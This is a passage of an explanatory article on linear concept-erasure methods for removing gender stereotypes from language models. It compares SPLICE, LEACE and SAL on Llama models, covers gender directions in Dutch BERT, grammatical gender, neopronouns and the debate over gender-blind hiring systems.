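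Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found the same overlap in individual neurons. They switched off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped answers. This lowered the average probability of a stereotyped answer from 68% to 47%, but it also lowered the probability of a factually correct one from 91% to 80%. StereoSet would not detect this loss, because its score improves when a model moves away from stereotypes and it has no items on factual gender. Some overlap is probably unavoidable near the output, since both kinds of prediction raise the probability of the same few words.

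### Erasing one label while preserving another

A user who can label what should stay can build that into the projection. SPLICE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, looks for the matrix P that moves the vectors x least while meeting two conditions:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here z is the label to erase and y is the label to preserve. Σ_xz is the covariance between the vectors and z. It gives the direction in which the vectors tend to shift as z increases. LEACE imposes only the first condition.

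Suppose the covariance with gender lies along (1, 0) and the covariance with occupation along (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example. SPLICE then turns any vector (a, b) into (0.75b, b), so "engineer" stays at (3, 4) and "he" becomes (0, 0). The first coordinate is now always 0.75 times the second, so it holds no separate information about gender. But if the model's output layer maps a positive first coordinate to "male", it will still do so for "engineer", so the choice of labels matters.

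Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama models to erase professions' stereotype ratings while preserving their definition ratings, which are high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They tested the edit on 101 professions that they had not used for fitting. Each number is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a rating rises by one point, so 1 means no effect. SAL is an ordinary projection at right angles to the erased direction.

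| Model | Rating | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Definition | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Definition | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotype | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Definition | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

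This is the clearest separation of stereotype from meaning in any of these studies. It also shows that preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. In both Llama 2 models, the effect of definitions grew by more than half. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of the 7B model, the effect reached 78, five times its original value.

SPLICE has no advantage if the user trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same directions then give the same predictions, because the classifier can undo any stretching or tilting of what remains. The method is also less reliable in deeper layers. On WinoBias, accuracy fell as they edited more layers, perhaps because preserving 40 professions at once constrains the projection too much.

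### Which gender does the direction capture?

Each of these methods relies on an estimate of where the stereotype lies, and the Dutch BERT study *Is She Even Relevant?* shows how misleading that estimate can be. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove derived a gender direction from a linear classifier that identified the gender of words such as "koningin" ("queen") with over 92% accuracy. They then applied that direction to job titles in sentences whose subject was explicitly a man or a woman, and checked whether each title fell on the side matching the subject's gender.

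It did so in 82.5% of sentences that matched the job's actual gender balance and 43.7% of those that went against it. For women in mostly male jobs, titles with a feminine suffix, such as "directrice", fell on the female side 83% of the time, while unmarked titles, such as "directeur", did so only 9% of the time.

The 9% may exaggerate how little the subject affects the model. The classifier has an intercept, but the printed formula for scoring job titles leaves it out and uses zero as the border between male and female. If the true border is elsewhere, many titles could count as male even though the word "woman" had shifted their scores. A misplaced border can't explain everything, though, because men in mostly female jobs also scored only 40%. The model was also small, trained on about 26 million words from books.

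The researchers acknowledge that their single direction may mix suffixes with stereotypes, so high accuracy on words like "queen" doesn't show which kind of gender a direction captures. Sent-Debias could instead remove factual gender and leave the stereotype. It compares sentences such as "She is a plumber" and "He is a plumber", which share the noun, so most of the stereotype attached to "plumber" cancels out in the difference. The difference mainly reflects the model's response to the pronoun, which is the factual gender that a user may want to keep. If the stereotype lies along another direction, the projection will miss it. A developer can check for this with sentences in which the pronoun and the stereotype disagree.

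### Languages with grammatical gender

Removing the stereotype while keeping the meaning is harder in languages that mark gender on most nouns. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) examined whether a test for English BERT would work in German. According to the Dutch study's summary, the test mostly detected the feminine suffix "-in", even for jobs held equally by women and men. Deleting such a signal would harm the grammar. A translator into German also needs factual gender information to choose correctly between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor".

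One remedy is to estimate two directions, as earlier researchers did for static embeddings. Nouns for objects, such as "water" and "table", provide the grammatical direction, and words such as "man" and "woman" provide the direction for people. This is hard to apply to Dutch, which doesn't systematically mark nouns for objects as masculine or feminine. Klein and colleagues suggest using invented job titles instead, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which have a gendered suffix but no associated stereotype.

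### People outside the binary

Projecting out the he–she direction can make non-binary people easier to single out. Suppose "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (−1, 0) and the neopronoun "xe" is (0, 1). Removing the first coordinate makes "he" and "she" identical but leaves "xe" unchanged. A classifier can then no longer distinguish men from women, but it can still distinguish both from people who use "xe". LEACE can equalise the averages of three groups, but it needs enough examples of each, and neopronouns are rare in training text.

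Models may also represent these pronouns badly to begin with, a problem that projecting out the difference between "he" and "she" would not fix. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), LLaMA-7B got neopronouns right only 16.5% of the time even when told which pronouns a person uses, and 51.6% of the time with two worked examples in the prompt. Newer models may do much better. *How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) found that models did worse on inference and pronoun resolution when gender-neutral pronouns replaced gendered ones, although Swedish readers had shown no such difficulty.

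### Should a fair system ignore gender?

Keeping factual gender makes sense for a model used to write or translate, but it is riskier for one used to judge people. Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that a classifier could easily recover a person's gender from a CV even after their filter, and would learn to rely on it if the training data had uneven numbers of women and men.

The argument for making a system blind to gender is that two people with the same qualifications should get the same answer. A system that cannot detect gender can't treat them differently because of it, whatever its training data or its operator's intentions. An organisation using such a system also doesn't have to decide how large a gap between women and men is acceptable. In the hiring test by Karvonen and Marks, the CVs differed only in names and pronouns, so ignoring gender was correct by design.

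The case for using gender to correct disparities is that real applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose 100 women and 100 men each have a two-year gap in their CVs. Most of the women were raising children, and 80 of the 100 women would do the job well, compared with 50 of the men. A gender-blind system can only use the combined rate of 65%. If it interviews only people with at least a 70% chance of success, it rejects everyone, including the 80 capable women. A system that uses gender interviews the women, but it also turns down 50 capable men because they are men, which defenders of gender-blind systems object to. Asking applicants why they took a break would serve both sides better, but an employer can't always get that information.

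Evidence from Bias in Bios supports the claim that erasing gender isn't enough. Holstege and colleagues measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession. LEACE reduced the gap from 14.2 to 12.1 points, but it was 13.1 after the last layer was retrained. The LEACE paper reported a larger initial reduction, but most of the gap came back after refitting.

Both sides can accept that even a gender-blind system depends on gender labels during development, since projection needs them to find its direction and an organisation needs them to check its error rates. They disagree about whether the system should also use gender when it makes a decision. If a disparity comes from the effect of a name or pronoun on the model's output, projection can reduce it without anyone settling that dispute. If it comes from differences in people's careers or in how they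 describe them, a gender projection will leave much of it in place, and closing the gap requires better information or a deliberate correction.
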